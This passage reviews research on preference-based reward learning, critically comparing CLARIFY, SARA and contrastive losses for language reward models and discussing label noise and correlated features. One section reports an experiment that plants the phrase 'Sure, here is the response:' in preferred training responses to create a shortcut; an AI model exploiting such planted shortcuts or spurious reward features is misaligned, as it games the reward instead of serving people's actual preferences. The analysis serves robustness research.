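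Mu and colleagues compared CLARIFY with a baseline on two tasks, dial-turn and sweep-into, using 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 queries. The preprint, as it stood in early June 2025, labels the baseline MR, but the results are probably OPRL's. At 1,000 queries, the baseline scores 57.33 on dial-turn and 61.00 on sweep-into. These match OPRL's means in the main results, where MR scores 14.46 and 23.25. Even with 100 queries, the baseline reaches 49.5 on dial-turn, more than three times MR's score with 1,000 in the main results. The spread on sweep-into also matches OPRL's exactly. On dial-turn, the spread is 5.02 here and 25.02 for OPRL in the main results, which looks like a typing error in one of the two places.

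The next table shows estimates of the number of usable labels, assuming the clear-query shares above hold at every budget. For the baseline, the OPRL estimate comes first and the MR estimate second.

| Method and queries | Usable labels, dial-turn | Success, dial-turn | Usable labels, sweep-into | Success, sweep-into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY, 100 | 76 | 59.5 ± 4.7 | 69 | 54.0 ± 2.2 |
| CLARIFY, 500 | 382 | 77.3 ± 6.9 | 343 | 68.7 ± 1.7 |
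| Baseline, 500 | 158 or 235 | 50.5 ± 6.0 | 128 or 183 | 56.7 ± 4.0 |
| Baseline, 1,000 | 317 or 470 | 57.3 ± 5.0 | 256 or 367 | 61.0 ± 7.5 |
| Baseline, 2,000 | 633 or 939 | 59.0 ± 5.7 | 512 or 733 | 63.3 ± 6.0 |

On dial-turn, CLARIFY with about 380 labels did much better than the baseline with at least 630, so having more labels can't explain its advantage, whichever method the baseline was. On sweep-into, the advantage is smaller and could partly be noise. CLARIFY stopped improving after 500 queries on both tasks, so most of the labels it collected between 500 and 1,000 queries made no difference to the policy.

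The simpler selection rule, based on past clarity alone, supports the same conclusion. It reached 61.3 ± 5.3 on dial-turn and 48.6 ± 10.7 on sweep-into, compared with 77.5 and 68.0 for CLARIFY's own rule. Mu and colleagues don't report how many of the simpler rule's queries were clear. If the rule worked as intended, it produced at least as many usable labels as CLARIFY's, but they were less informative. On sweep-into, it even did worse than OPRL.

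Stopping each method after the same number of answered queries would make for a cleaner test. It would show how much of CLARIFY's lead on tasks such as hammer, where it had five times as many labels as OPRL, comes from having more labels.

### What the two contrastive losses contribute

Mu and colleagues also trained the encoder with one or both contrastive losses removed. On sweep-into the success rates were as follows.

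| Contrastive losses | Success rate, sweep-into |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40.0 ± 11.3 |
| Ambiguity loss only | 52.8 ± 17.0 |
| Quadrilateral loss only | 62.2 ± 4.9 |
| Both | 68.0 ± 3.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the quadrilateral loss. On dial-turn, too, it reached 71.3 ± 8.8 by itself, against 77.5 ± 3.0 for both losses together. This is a little surprising, since only the ambiguity loss uses the skipped queries. But the quadrilateral loss separates good segments from bad ones, and with this labeller a query is clear when its two segments differ greatly in quality. Adding the ambiguity loss raised the score by about 6 points on each task, which is between 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors if these results also come from six runs. Mu and colleagues attribute the unstable results of the ambiguity loss alone to overfitting early in training.

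CLARIFY describes the version with neither loss as similar to OPRL, but on sweep-into it scores 21 points below OPRL's 61.0. Filtering by distances in an embedding that contains no preference information seems to hurt performance there, perhaps because it favours pairs that differ in ways irrelevant to the task. CLARIFY improves on disagreement sampling by 7 points on this task, so the 28-point gap between the first and last rows overstates its contribution.

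The experiments lack an obvious control, which is to discard pairs whose predicted returns are close and apply disagreement sampling to the rest. The reward model already predicts a return for every segment, so this would need no encoder or contrastive loss. The predictions would be poor early in training, but so is an embedding trained on 50 answers. Without this comparison, the experiments give stronger evidence for filtering out near-ties than for using contrastive training to find them.

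Mu and colleagues also present pictures of the embedding as evidence. In most tasks, segments with high returns form one cluster and segments with low returns another, with a gradual transition between them. They made the pictures with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together while flattening many dimensions into two. It does not preserve larger distances, which the selection rule uses, so the pictures show that the encoder has learned something about quality but not that its distances predict how clear a comparison will be. The claim that CLARIFY is robust to the loss weights rests on similar pictures for the drawer-open task, not on the success of the resulting policies.

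### The test with human labellers

The human evaluation compares CLARIFY with OPRL on the walker-walk task. Each method had three runs of 100 queries, in batches of 20, and the labelers could skip queries.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the policy | 421 ± 52 | 266 ± 34 |
| Share of queries answered | 63.3% ± 8.5 | 53.3% ± 6.2 |
| Answers that agree with the true return | 87.1% ± 9.2 | 66.7% ± 4.7 |

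Here the two methods have similar numbers of usable labels, about 63 and 53 per run, and differ mainly in how many of those labels were wrong. CLARIFY had about 8 wrong labels per run and OPRL about 18. This is the closest the paper comes to comparing the methods at equal numbers of labels, and it suggests that CLARIFY's benefit with human labelers comes more from the accuracy of the labels than from their quantity.

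The simulated labeller answered only 16% of OPRL's queries on this task, while people answered 53% and seem to have guessed many of their answers. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, an accuracy of 66.7% means that they knew a third of the answers they gave, or 18% of all the queries. For CLARIFY, the same calculation gives 74% of the answers and 47% of the queries. The simulated labeller, which never guesses, also answered 47% of CLARIFY's queries. With so few runs the close agreement may be luck, but it suggests that ε = 0.5 describes fairly well what people can tell apart on this task.

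The main results don't include this guessing, and none of their labels are wrong. When people gave the labels, both methods' returns were far below the 796 and 646 they reached in simulation. The human runs also had half as many queries, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to labeling mistakes.

The authors again did the labelling, and the paper describes no attempt to hide which method had chosen each pair. Someone who expects CLARIFY's pairs to be clear may look harder for a difference. This could affect the share of queries answered, though that difference is small enough to be chance. It is less likely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy, because looking harder does not make two nearly equal clips differ. In a smaller test on dial-turn, hammer and walker-walk, with 20 labels per run, CLARIFY's queries were also clearer than OPRL's and the answers more accurate.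 But policies were trained from human answers only on walker-walk, and three runs per method are very few.

In a lay summary for the ICML conference, Mu and colleagues say CLARIFY reduces unclear feedback by 20 to 40%. In the human test, the unclear share fell from 47% to 37%, a reduction of about a fifth. In the simulations, the reduction relative to OPRL ranged from 37% on walker-walk to 65% on dial-turn.

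### A rerun on exploratory data

Not all later papers on offline preference learning include CLARIFY. *OPRIDE* (2026) compares another way of choosing queries with OPRL, PT and an information-based method, but not with CLARIFY. Yang and colleagues reran CLARIFY as a baseline for their method based on reward-free representations, using 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, 2,000 queries and five seeds. The table gives each robot's average return over its four tasks. In PointMass, a point has to reach one of four corners.

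| Robot | CLARIFY | OPRL | LiRE | Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 271.5 | 276.4 | 313.4 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 248.9 | 253.8 | 232.5 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 602.9 | 631.1 | 378.7 | 846.9 |
| PointMass | 317.8 | 337.5 | 102.3 | 570.8 |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, CLARIFY no longer outperforms OPRL. Its mean is lower on 13 of the 16 tasks, usually by a small amount, with the clearest deficit on the quadruped's walking task (351 ± 16 against 421 ± 33). Yang and colleagues were proposing a rival to both methods, so they had no obvious reason to favour OPRL, but the result may still depend on how they set up each baseline.

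The PointMass result is easy to explain because the simulated labeller there ranked every pair. The filter had no unclear queries to remove and could only restrict which queries were chosen. For the other three robots, the labeller declared a tie when the returns were close, so the filter should have helped.

The recordings may be why it did not. Mu and colleagues used the training histories of agents, which range from clumsy to skilled behaviour and so contain many pairs of clearly different quality. The recordings in the rerun come from agents that explored for novelty without any task. If nearly all the segments are poor, few pairs differ enough to rank, and a filter cannot create more of them.

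It is also possible that better queries could not have helped. On Walker's walking task, the five existing preference methods all scored between 199 and 220, although they select and use their answers in very different ways. Yang and colleagues' method reached 962 from the same recordings. The recordings are therefore good enough for learning to walk well, and the choice of queries probably did not hold the five methods back. The problem may instead be how they compute a policy from such recordings. The comparison lacks the reference that Mu and colleagues included, a policy trained by the baselines' algorithm on the true reward. If that policy also scored about 220, the rerun would provide no evidence about CLARIFY's queries on this task, whereas a score of 800 would make the rerun strong evidence that the filter's benefit does not carry over to exploratory data.

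## Reward models with contrastively trained representations

CLARIFY uses its contrastive encoder only to help choose the questions. An encoder that separates good behaviour from bad could also supply the reward, by scoring new behaviour higher the closer its embedding is to those of segments people preferred. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA; Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) takes this approach, mainly to cope with wrong labels. For language models, researchers have more often added a contrastive loss to the Bradley-Terry loss of an ordinary reward model.

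### From a set of winners to a reward

SARA first sorts the segments from the labelled pairs into two sets, one for preferred segments and one for rejected segments. If the person judged two segments equally good, both go into both sets. After this step, the method no longer uses the original pairings.

A first network turns each segment into a vector. The program splits the winners at random into two groups and does the same with the losers. A second network combines the vectors in each group into one embedding, giving P₁ and P₂ for the winners and N₁ and N₂ for the losers. The training loss is InfoNCE, with each embedding serving as the anchor in turn. When P₁ is the anchor, for example, P₂ is the positive and N₁ and N₂ are the negatives. Both networks are transformers, so the second can give some vectors in a group more weight than others.

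The program draws new groups in every pass over the data. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to split a hundred winners into two equal groups, so the encoder is unlikely to memorise a particular split. It has to lower the loss by encoding features that most winners share and most losers lack.

After training, the encoder reads all the winners as one set and returns a fixed vector, z*. To score a recording at step t, SARA encodes the recording up to that step, giving z(t), and sets

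reward at step t = cosine similarity of z(t) and z*.

An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on these rewards. Each reward scores the behaviour so far, so a stumble near the start of a recording can lower the reward of many later steps. Unlike Bradley-Terry rewards, these are not trained so that their sum over a segment predicts a person's choice.

The general formula in the paper is α times the similarity to the winners minus β times the similarity to the losers. Rajaram and colleagues found that α = 1 and β = 0 worked well. Ignoring the losers at this stage discards no information when InfoNCE is at its minimum, because the winners' embeddings all point one way and the losers' point the opposite way. The similarity to the losers is then the negative of the similarity to the winners, so setting β = 1 would only double every reward.

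Yang and colleagues' method, which is based on reward-free representations, also scores behaviour by comparing it with a single vector. They show that fitting this vector to the comparisons amounts to minimising the contrastive loss that Chen and colleagues used for images, provided two conditions hold. The pre-training of their encoders usually enforces both. However, Yang and colleagues' loss has a separate term for each pair of winner and loser, so it keeps the pairings, and every wrong label directly affects the vector.

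### Why a few wrong labels do less harm

At a predicted reward difference of 2, a wrong label gives a Bradley-Terry reward model a gradient of magnitude 0.88 and a correct label only 0.12, so one wrong label cancels about seven correct ones on equally clear pairs. Rajaram and colleagues point out that this ratio keeps growing with the predicted difference, reaching about 55 at a difference of 4. The ratio overstates the problem, because the gradient from a wrong label never exceeds 1 and the ratio grows because the gradient from correct labels shrinks almost to zero.

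With unlimited data, random errors would not reverse the ranking. They would shrink the best-fitting reward difference but keep its sign, as with the labellers who split 60 to 40. The difference is 2.2 if 10% of the answers about a pair are wrong, and 0.4 if 40% are. But an experimenter usually has a few hundred answers about different pairs, and a network flexible enough to fit the wrong ones individually.

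Using a set of winners reduces the effect of any segments wrongly labeled as winners. Suppose, for simplicity, that good segments have the embedding (1, 0), poor segments have (0, 1), and z* is the plain average of the winners' embeddings.

| Poor segments among the winners | Reward of a good segment | Reward of a poor segment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
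| 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The gap shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, and at 50% it is gone. The trained encoder may do better than an average because it can learn to give atypical members less weight. Rajaram and colleagues support this with a t-SNE plot of segments from Hopper, the one-legged robot. Some segments that people preferred had a low true reward, and these lie far from z*, although the encoder never saw the true reward.

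### What the pairings contain

Suppose people prefer a segment with a return of 10 to one with a return of 8, and a segment with a return of 3 to one with a return of 1. The winners are 10 and 3, and the losers are 8 and 1. If people had instead preferred 10 to 1 and 3 to 8, the sets of winners and losers would be the same, although the preference for 3 over 8 would mean they want something other than a high return. A Bradley-Terry model can distinguish the two cases, but SARA can't.

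The loss is mild when the queries pair segments at random. A segment that is better than 70% of the others wins about 70% of its comparisons, so the chance of winning rises steadily with quality. Rajaram and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who showed for language models that predicting whether a response is a winner is enough to preserve the order of the true rewards. This may not hold when the learner selects its queries. If it mostly compares excellent segments with each other, half of them end up among the losers.

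Scoring by similarity also favours the typical winner. A robot that runs faster than any winner in the data may resemble the winners less than an average winner does, and so get a lower reward. A Bradley-Terry reward can keep rising beyond the range of the data. This is useful when the extrapolation is right, but it also produced the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' reaching task. SARA's reward can't exceed 1, which limits the size of such an error.

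If some people prefer fast runners and others prefer careful ones, a single z* may end up between the two styles. For future work, Rajaram and colleagues suggest training with three sets (fast winners, slow winners and losers) and using SARA where a person picks a few good recordings out of a pool.

### Tests at four error rates

The tests used recordings and human comparisons published by other researchers, with 100 to 500 labelled pairs per task. Four of the six main tasks involve one of two simulated robots, Hopper or the two-legged Walker2d. Each robot has one dataset from the training of a moderately skilled agent ("medium-replay") and one that mixes moderate with expert behaviour ("medium-expert"). The other two tasks involve a robot arm working in a kitchen. Rajaram and colleagues flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random, leaving ties unchanged, and ran every method with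 eight random seeds.

The experiments compared SARA with three other methods. Preference Transformer (PT), which also appeared in the CLARIFY experiments, fits a Bradley-Terry reward. PT+ADT adds a filter that drops up to 30% of the queries, choosing those whose labels the model currently fits worst. DPPO uses the comparisons to infer preferences over the whole dataset, then trains a policy on them with a contrastive loss, without a reward model. The table shows normalised returns averaged over the six tasks, where 100 is roughly expert level.

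| Labels flipped | SARA | PT | PT+ADT | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

SARA and PT perform about equally until 20% of the labels are wrong, at which point SARA leads by about ten points. SARA's average holds steady up to 20% wrong labels and drops at 40%, as the gap does in the simplified example.

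Other methods beat SARA in several cases that the averages don't show. On Hopper's medium-expert data with no flipped labels, DPPO scored 108.1, PT 89.6 and SARA 80.5. With 20% of the labels flipped, DPPO fell to 28.9 on the same data, the largest drop in the experiment, but with 40% flipped it scored 55.1, so chance plays a large part in the individual results. On one kitchen dataset with 40% flipped, SARA had the lowest score of the four methods, 42.7, while PT scored 49.5. Rajaram and colleagues accept that Bradley-Terry models do well when the labels are good and the data contain plenty of expert behaviour, and they recommend SARA when labellers make mistakes.

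They also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative. They counted each task at each error rate as one case, for a total of 24. SARA won 16 of these against PT and 18 against each of the others, with p-values below 0.01. But the four cases from each task share the same recordings and most of the same labels, so they aren't independent. Averaging each task over the four error rates leaves six cases, and the same test then gives p-values of about 0.06 against PT and DPPO and 0.03 against PT+ADT. This is still some evidence for SARA, but it is weaker than the published p-values imply.

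### Returns and rewards on easy recordings

All these tasks come from D4RL, where a policy can score well even with a wrong reward, so a high return is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 76.2, slightly less than SARA's or PT's policies with unflipped labels. On Walker2d's medium-expert data with 40% of the labels flipped, PT's learned reward had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward, but its policy still scored 93.7, compared with 107.6 for the policy trained on the true reward.

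The correlations are more informative. Rajaram and colleagues compared the learned and true rewards for every step in the recordings. The table again shows averages over the six tasks. DPPO is absent because it does not learn a reward.

| Labels flipped | SARA | PT | PT+ADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

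SARA has the highest correlation for every task at every error rate. Its lead is large even without flipped labels, so it can't come only from tolerance of noise. The measure may also favour SARA. Bradley-Terry fits only the returns of segments, so its rewards can differ from the true ones by a harmless potential, which would still lower the correlation. A fairer test would also correlate the returns of whole segments.

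Individual runs vary widely around these averages. On Hopper's medium-expert data with 20% of the labels flipped, SARA's mean correlation was 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.55 across the eight seeds, so in some runs the learned reward was probably higher for worse behaviour. Someone using SARA without access to the true reward would not know whether this had happened in their run.

### What the ablation leaves open

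To test whether the sets matter, Rajaram and colleagues built a version that contrasts the embeddings of individual segments instead of sets. A Bradley-Terry reward model then learns from these embeddings and the original pairs. Learning to Discern, an earlier method that filters recordings for robots to imitate, follows much the same two steps. The table gives the average return at error rates of 10%, 20% and 40%.

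| Recordings | SARA | Contrastive loss on single segments, then Bradley-Terry | PT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 77.5 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 84.5 | 82.5 | 66.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 74.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.7 | 108.9 | 104.3 |

SARA did better than the altered version in 9 of the 12 combinations of task and error rate, and by a wide margin on the two medium-replay datasets. The altered version also has a contrastively trained encoder, but on those two datasets it did no better than PT, which doesn't have one. So a contrastive loss alone does not explain SARA's results.

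The altered version of SARA removes the sets and brings back the Bradley-Terry loss, and either change could have caused the drop in performance. To separate their effects, one could contrast single segments and then score new behaviour by its similarity to the average winner. If this did as well as SARA, the benefit would come from giving up Bradley-Terry, and the second network would be unnecessary.

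### Random flips and human mistakes

Random flips reverse the same proportion of obvious answers as close ones, whereas people mostly go wrong on close pairs, as the tests for S-EPOA and CLARIFY indicated. When a Bradley-Terry model predicts a reward difference of 0.1, a wrong label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.525 with respect to that difference, little more than the 0.475 from a correct label, and the wrong label is only slightly wrong. In SARA, such a mistake swaps two segments of similar quality between the sets, which hardly changes either set. Both methods should therefore suffer less from human mistakes than from random flips, and the difference should be larger for Bradley-Terry because random flips hurt it most.

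The row with no flipped labels comes closest to a test of real mistakes, since people supplied those labels and presumably got some wrong. SARA and PT had nearly the same average return in that row. Consistent errors are a separate case, because if most labellers mistake an upright posture for speed, most of the winners will be upright walkers, and z* will represent them.

### A contrastive loss inside a language reward model

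By early 2024, researchers were adding contrastive losses to language reward models to help them distinguish chosen from rejected responses. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "contrastive" to describe a penalty computed from baseline responses rather than how a network arranges its embeddings.

A standard language reward model reads a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and forms a vector at each token, but computes the score from only the last vector. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, added a loss on the intermediate vectors. Their idea comes from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. Here the goal is a good final response, such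 as a correct solution.

For each comparison, the program draws two random tokens from the preferred response. Their vectors form the positive pair, with the later one as the goal. The negative pair consists of a random token from the preferred response and a random token from the rejected one. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the cosine similarities of the two pairs and σ is the logistic function, then

contrastive loss = −log σ(s⁺) − log(1 − σ(s⁻)),

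total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · contrastive loss,

where λ sets the balance. The paper prints the contrastive part without the minus signs, which would train the opposite of what the text describes.

The contrastive loss can fall for reasons that have little to do with quality, because both tokens in a positive pair come from the same response, while those in a negative pair come from two different responses.

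| What the encoder does | s⁺ | s⁻ | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every token the same vector | 1 | 1 | 1.63 |
| Gives each response its own direction, at right angles to the others | 1 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gives all preferred responses one direction and all rejected ones the opposite | 1 | −1 | 0.63 |

The encoder in the middle row identifies which response a token belongs to but captures nothing about which response is better. It still achieves 62% of the possible reduction, so only the remaining 38% requires learning something that carries over to new responses. The Bradley-Terry loss also trains this network and presumably helps push it towards the encoder in the last row.

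After training, Nath and colleagues average the final vectors of all preferred responses to get a general goal, much like SARA's z*. They use the similarity between this goal and the vector at any token to estimate how promising the response is at that point. The scoring layer still produces the reward.

### Gains on mathematics and dialogue

Most of their tests use school and competition maths problems. Each training comparison pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one for the same problem, so no labeller had to judge a near-tie. The results show whether the method improves what a reward model learns from clear comparisons, but they can't show that it handles unclear ones.

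Nath and colleagues measured the reward models by AUROC, the chance that a random correct solution gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. The contrastive loss raised AUROC by about 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.09 on MATH, two benchmarks whose training problems supplied the comparisons, and by an average of 0.04 on five other benchmarks. The contrastively trained model was also mostly better at judging unfinished solutions.

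Nath and colleagues used the estimate at each token to filter solutions. From 50 solutions per problem, they discarded those whose similarity to the goal was below zero and took the most common answer among the rest. On MATH, this removed 66% of the solutions and raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.6%. On GSM8K, it removed 36% and raised accuracy from 84.8% to 86.0%.

When Nath and colleagues trained a policy on each reward model, the gains were smaller, averaging 1.7 percentage points. The policy with the contrastive reward model solved 45.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 43.4% for the policy with the standard one and 43.6% for the starting model. They suggest that the comparisons limited the gain, because a different language model had written all the solutions being compared.

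The dialogue experiments used comparisons in which people judged how helpful or harmless a response was. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. Some of these judgements were surely close, but a single accuracy figure can't show whether the improvement came from the close pairs or the easy ones.

Because the loss teaches the network to recognise where a response is heading, an unfinished response can receive a high reward if it looks likely to end well. This side effect is useful for mathematics, but a story should receive a lower reward if its ending is missing. Nath and colleagues tried a larger scoring layer to separate the reward from the prediction of where a response is heading, and they list this separation as future work.

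### A second team's results

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested the goal-conditioned loss as a baseline for their own method. They are not the team behind the reward-free representations. They used the same mathematical comparisons with a newer 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math, and ran everything three times. "Familiar" benchmarks are those that match the training data.

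| Measure | Standard reward model | With goal-conditioned loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly ranked pairs, mathematics, familiar | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Correctly ranked pairs, mathematics, other | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| Correctly ranked pairs, dialogue, familiar | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| Correctly ranked pairs, dialogue, other | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| Problems solved by the trained policy, familiar | 67.8% | 72.5% |
| Problems solved by the trained policy, other | 83.1% | 88.5% |

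The reward model's accuracy hardly changed overall. It fell from 60.2% to 56.2% on MATH and rose from 75.5% to 80.3% on GSM8K. On dialogue it rose by half a point, compared with the 2.3 points Nath and colleagues reported. But the trained policies improved by about 5 points, more than in the original paper.

Part of the disagreement about accuracy may come from how the two teams measured it. Nath and colleagues scored one solution per problem and compared scores across problems, while Yang and colleagues ranked pairs of solutions. If a reward model gives the correct and incorrect solutions to one problem 5 and 4, and those to another problem 1 and 0, it ranks both pairs correctly. But the correct solution that scored 1 ranks below the incorrect one that scored 4, so the AUROC across problems is only 0.75. The Bradley-Terry loss compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to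 all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it. A contrastive loss that moves all good solutions towards one region could bring the prompts onto a common scale, which would raise the AUROC without improving any ranking within a problem. The disagreement may also come from the change of base model.

Most of the policies' improvement on unfamiliar benchmarks comes from GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with awkward numbers. The policy solved 50.3% of these problems when trained with the standard reward model and 70.1% when trained with the contrastive one, which accounts for 4.0 points of the 5.4-point average gain. Before reinforcement learning, the policy solved 54.5%, so training with the standard reward model made it worse. The contrastive loss may therefore have helped mainly by preventing this failure.

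The dialogue experiments compare the goal-conditioned policy with the standard reward model's policy only indirectly. Yang and colleagues had another language model judge their own policy's responses against those of each of these policies. On familiar prompts, their policy won 54.8% and lost 12.1% of its comparisons with the standard reward model's policy. It won 42.3% and lost 16.1% against the goal-conditioned policy, which was therefore the stronger opponent.

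Another baseline in the same experiments, InfoRM, shows that a reward model's accuracy on pairs can be a poor predictor of how well its policy performs. InfoRM, which limits how much information passes through its representation, ranked 66.1% of the familiar pairs correctly, close to the standard model's 67.9%. But the policy trained with it solved 48.0% of the familiar problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues found the same gap between accuracy and policy performance with small networks and simulated robots, and it evidently persists in models with billions of parameters.

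### How the embedding affects the ordinary loss

Even without a contrastive term, the arrangement of the embeddings influences what a reward model learns. Most language reward models compute the score as w · h, where h is the final vector of the response and w is a list of learned weights. For a preferred response with vector h⁺ and a rejected one with vector h⁻, the Bradley-Terry loss moves w in the direction of

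(1 − p) · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Take two comparisons with the same p, one whose vectors are 0.5 apart and one whose vectors are 2 apart. The model is equally wrong about both, but the distant pair changes w four times as much. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) introduces the term "representation distance bias" for this effect and proposes a normalised loss, NormBT, to counter it.

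Where a contrastive loss succeeds in pushing winners away from losers, it will strengthen the bias. Clear comparisons, whose embeddings it has moved apart, then influence the scoring layer more, and comparisons between similar responses influence it less. This is useful if the labels on similar pairs are mostly guesses, but if they are careful judgements about a small difference, the reward model learns less from them than it should. None of the experiments above measured this.

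Recent evidence from reward models that judge text and images together suggests that the form of the loss matters less than the choice of comparisons. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that no change to the training procedure, including the form of the loss, moved the benchmark score by more than 0.014. The choice of pairs and the pre-trained network that supplied the embeddings mattered more. Automatically mined pairs improved the reward model more than the same number of curated pairs. Because that work used pre-trained embeddings, the result doesn't rule out gains from retraining them with a contrastive loss, as Nath and colleagues did.

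### A planted shortcut

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of a misleading feature in the comparisons. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred responses in the dialogue data and 20% of the rejected ones. The phrase adds nothing to a response, but a reward model based only on its presence would be right far more often than wrong. In the test data, 30% of preferred and 30% of rejected responses began with the phrase, so it no longer indicated which response was preferred.

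The standard reward model's accuracy on familiar prompts fell by 11.4 points, from 70.6% to 59.2%. With the goal-conditioned contrastive loss, it fell by 8.9 points, from 71.1% to 62.2%. On unfamiliar prompts, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for the standard model and 3.8 points with the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss reduced the drop in both cases, but by less than half.

This is not surprising, because the loss pulls together vectors from the same preferred response and pushes them away from vectors of the rejected one. If only the preferred response opens with the phrase, the vector of every later token can contain some information about that opening, which distinguishes the two responses as well as their difference in quality does. SARA would have the same problem, since its sets are designed to find features that most preferred responses share and most rejected ones lack.

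## What a contrastive loss can separate when features vary together

The aim here is to separate features rather than queries. In the planted-phrase experiment, a fifth of the rejected responses also began with the phrase, so the data held some evidence that the phrase was not what people preferred. When two features always occur together, the data holds no such evidence, and neither a contrastive loss computed from preference labels nor the Bradley-Terry loss can separate them.

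### Three encoders with the same loss

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The loss depends only on the labels and on the embeddings of the recorded segments.
2. In every recorded segment, one feature determines the other.
3. The encoder is flexible enough to compute either feature.

So for every encoder that tracks speed, there is another that tracks posture and gives each recorded segment the same embedding. Both encoders have the same loss, whatever formula is used to compute it.

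This example has four recorded segments, A to D, in which speed and posture happen to be equal, and an unrecorded crouched sprint, E. The true return is again 0.4 times speed plus 0.6 times posture.

| Segment | Speed | Posture | True return | Speed encoder | Posture encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
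| E (not recorded) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the labeller skips only A–B, the closest pair. The five clear pairs are 3.2 apart on average and the unclear pair is 1 apart, so CLARIFY's ambiguity loss is −2.2 for both encoders. The quadrilateral loss is also the same for both, and so is the reconstruction loss, because the decoder receives the same embeddings. But the speed encoder places the sprint at the same point as D, the best segment, while the posture encoder places it at the same point as A, the worst.

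An encoder that gives each feature its own axis and divides both values by √2 produces the same distances between A, B, C and D. A contrastive loss therefore neither rules out nor favours an encoder that separates the features.

The choice then depends on factors other than the loss, such as the network's architecture, initial weights and optimiser. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) finds that gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions is a key reason why contrastive encoders drop some features. In the robot example, the encoder would probably track whichever of speed and posture is easier to compute from joint angles, even though ease of computation has nothing to do with what people want. A language reward model has an advantage because it starts from a network trained on vast amounts of text in which, say, length and correctness vary separately. This may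 help it track the right feature, but the information comes from pre-training, not the contrastive loss.

### Strong but imperfect correlation

Real features rarely vary together perfectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, borrow a condition from causal inference that they call latent positivity, which requires every combination of the features to have some chance of appearing in the data. If it holds, unlimited data would reveal how much each feature matters. With limited data, how well this can be estimated depends on how often the features don't vary together.

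Suppose both features count in favour of a segment and labels contain no errors. Then only pairs in which the features conflict bear on the weights, since a segment that is ahead on both always wins. If the differences between segments follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The second column of the table uses this formula. The other two apply the same assumptions to the weights 0.4 and 0.6, and the third column is for a labeller who skips the half of all pairs with the smallest return differences.

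| Correlation | Conflicting pairs | Conflicting pairs among the answered half | Pairs that speed alone ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 5% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 14% | under 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 5% | almost none | 97% |
| 1 | 0% | none | 100% |

The third column falls quickly because features that nearly always agree can conflict only slightly, which leaves the two options nearly tied. At a correlation of 0.9, about 144 of 1,000 random queries would provide evidence about the weights, but this labeller would skip practically all of them. A method that avoids unclear queries therefore loses nearly all the evidence that could separate strongly correlated features.

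Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how correlation between features affects ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second. They drew sets of 15,000 training comparisons from this collection, varying how strongly the two scores were correlated. They trained the reward models only on the text and the labels derived from the true reward. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and the other contained only pairs in which the two scores conflicted.

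| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, conflicting pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

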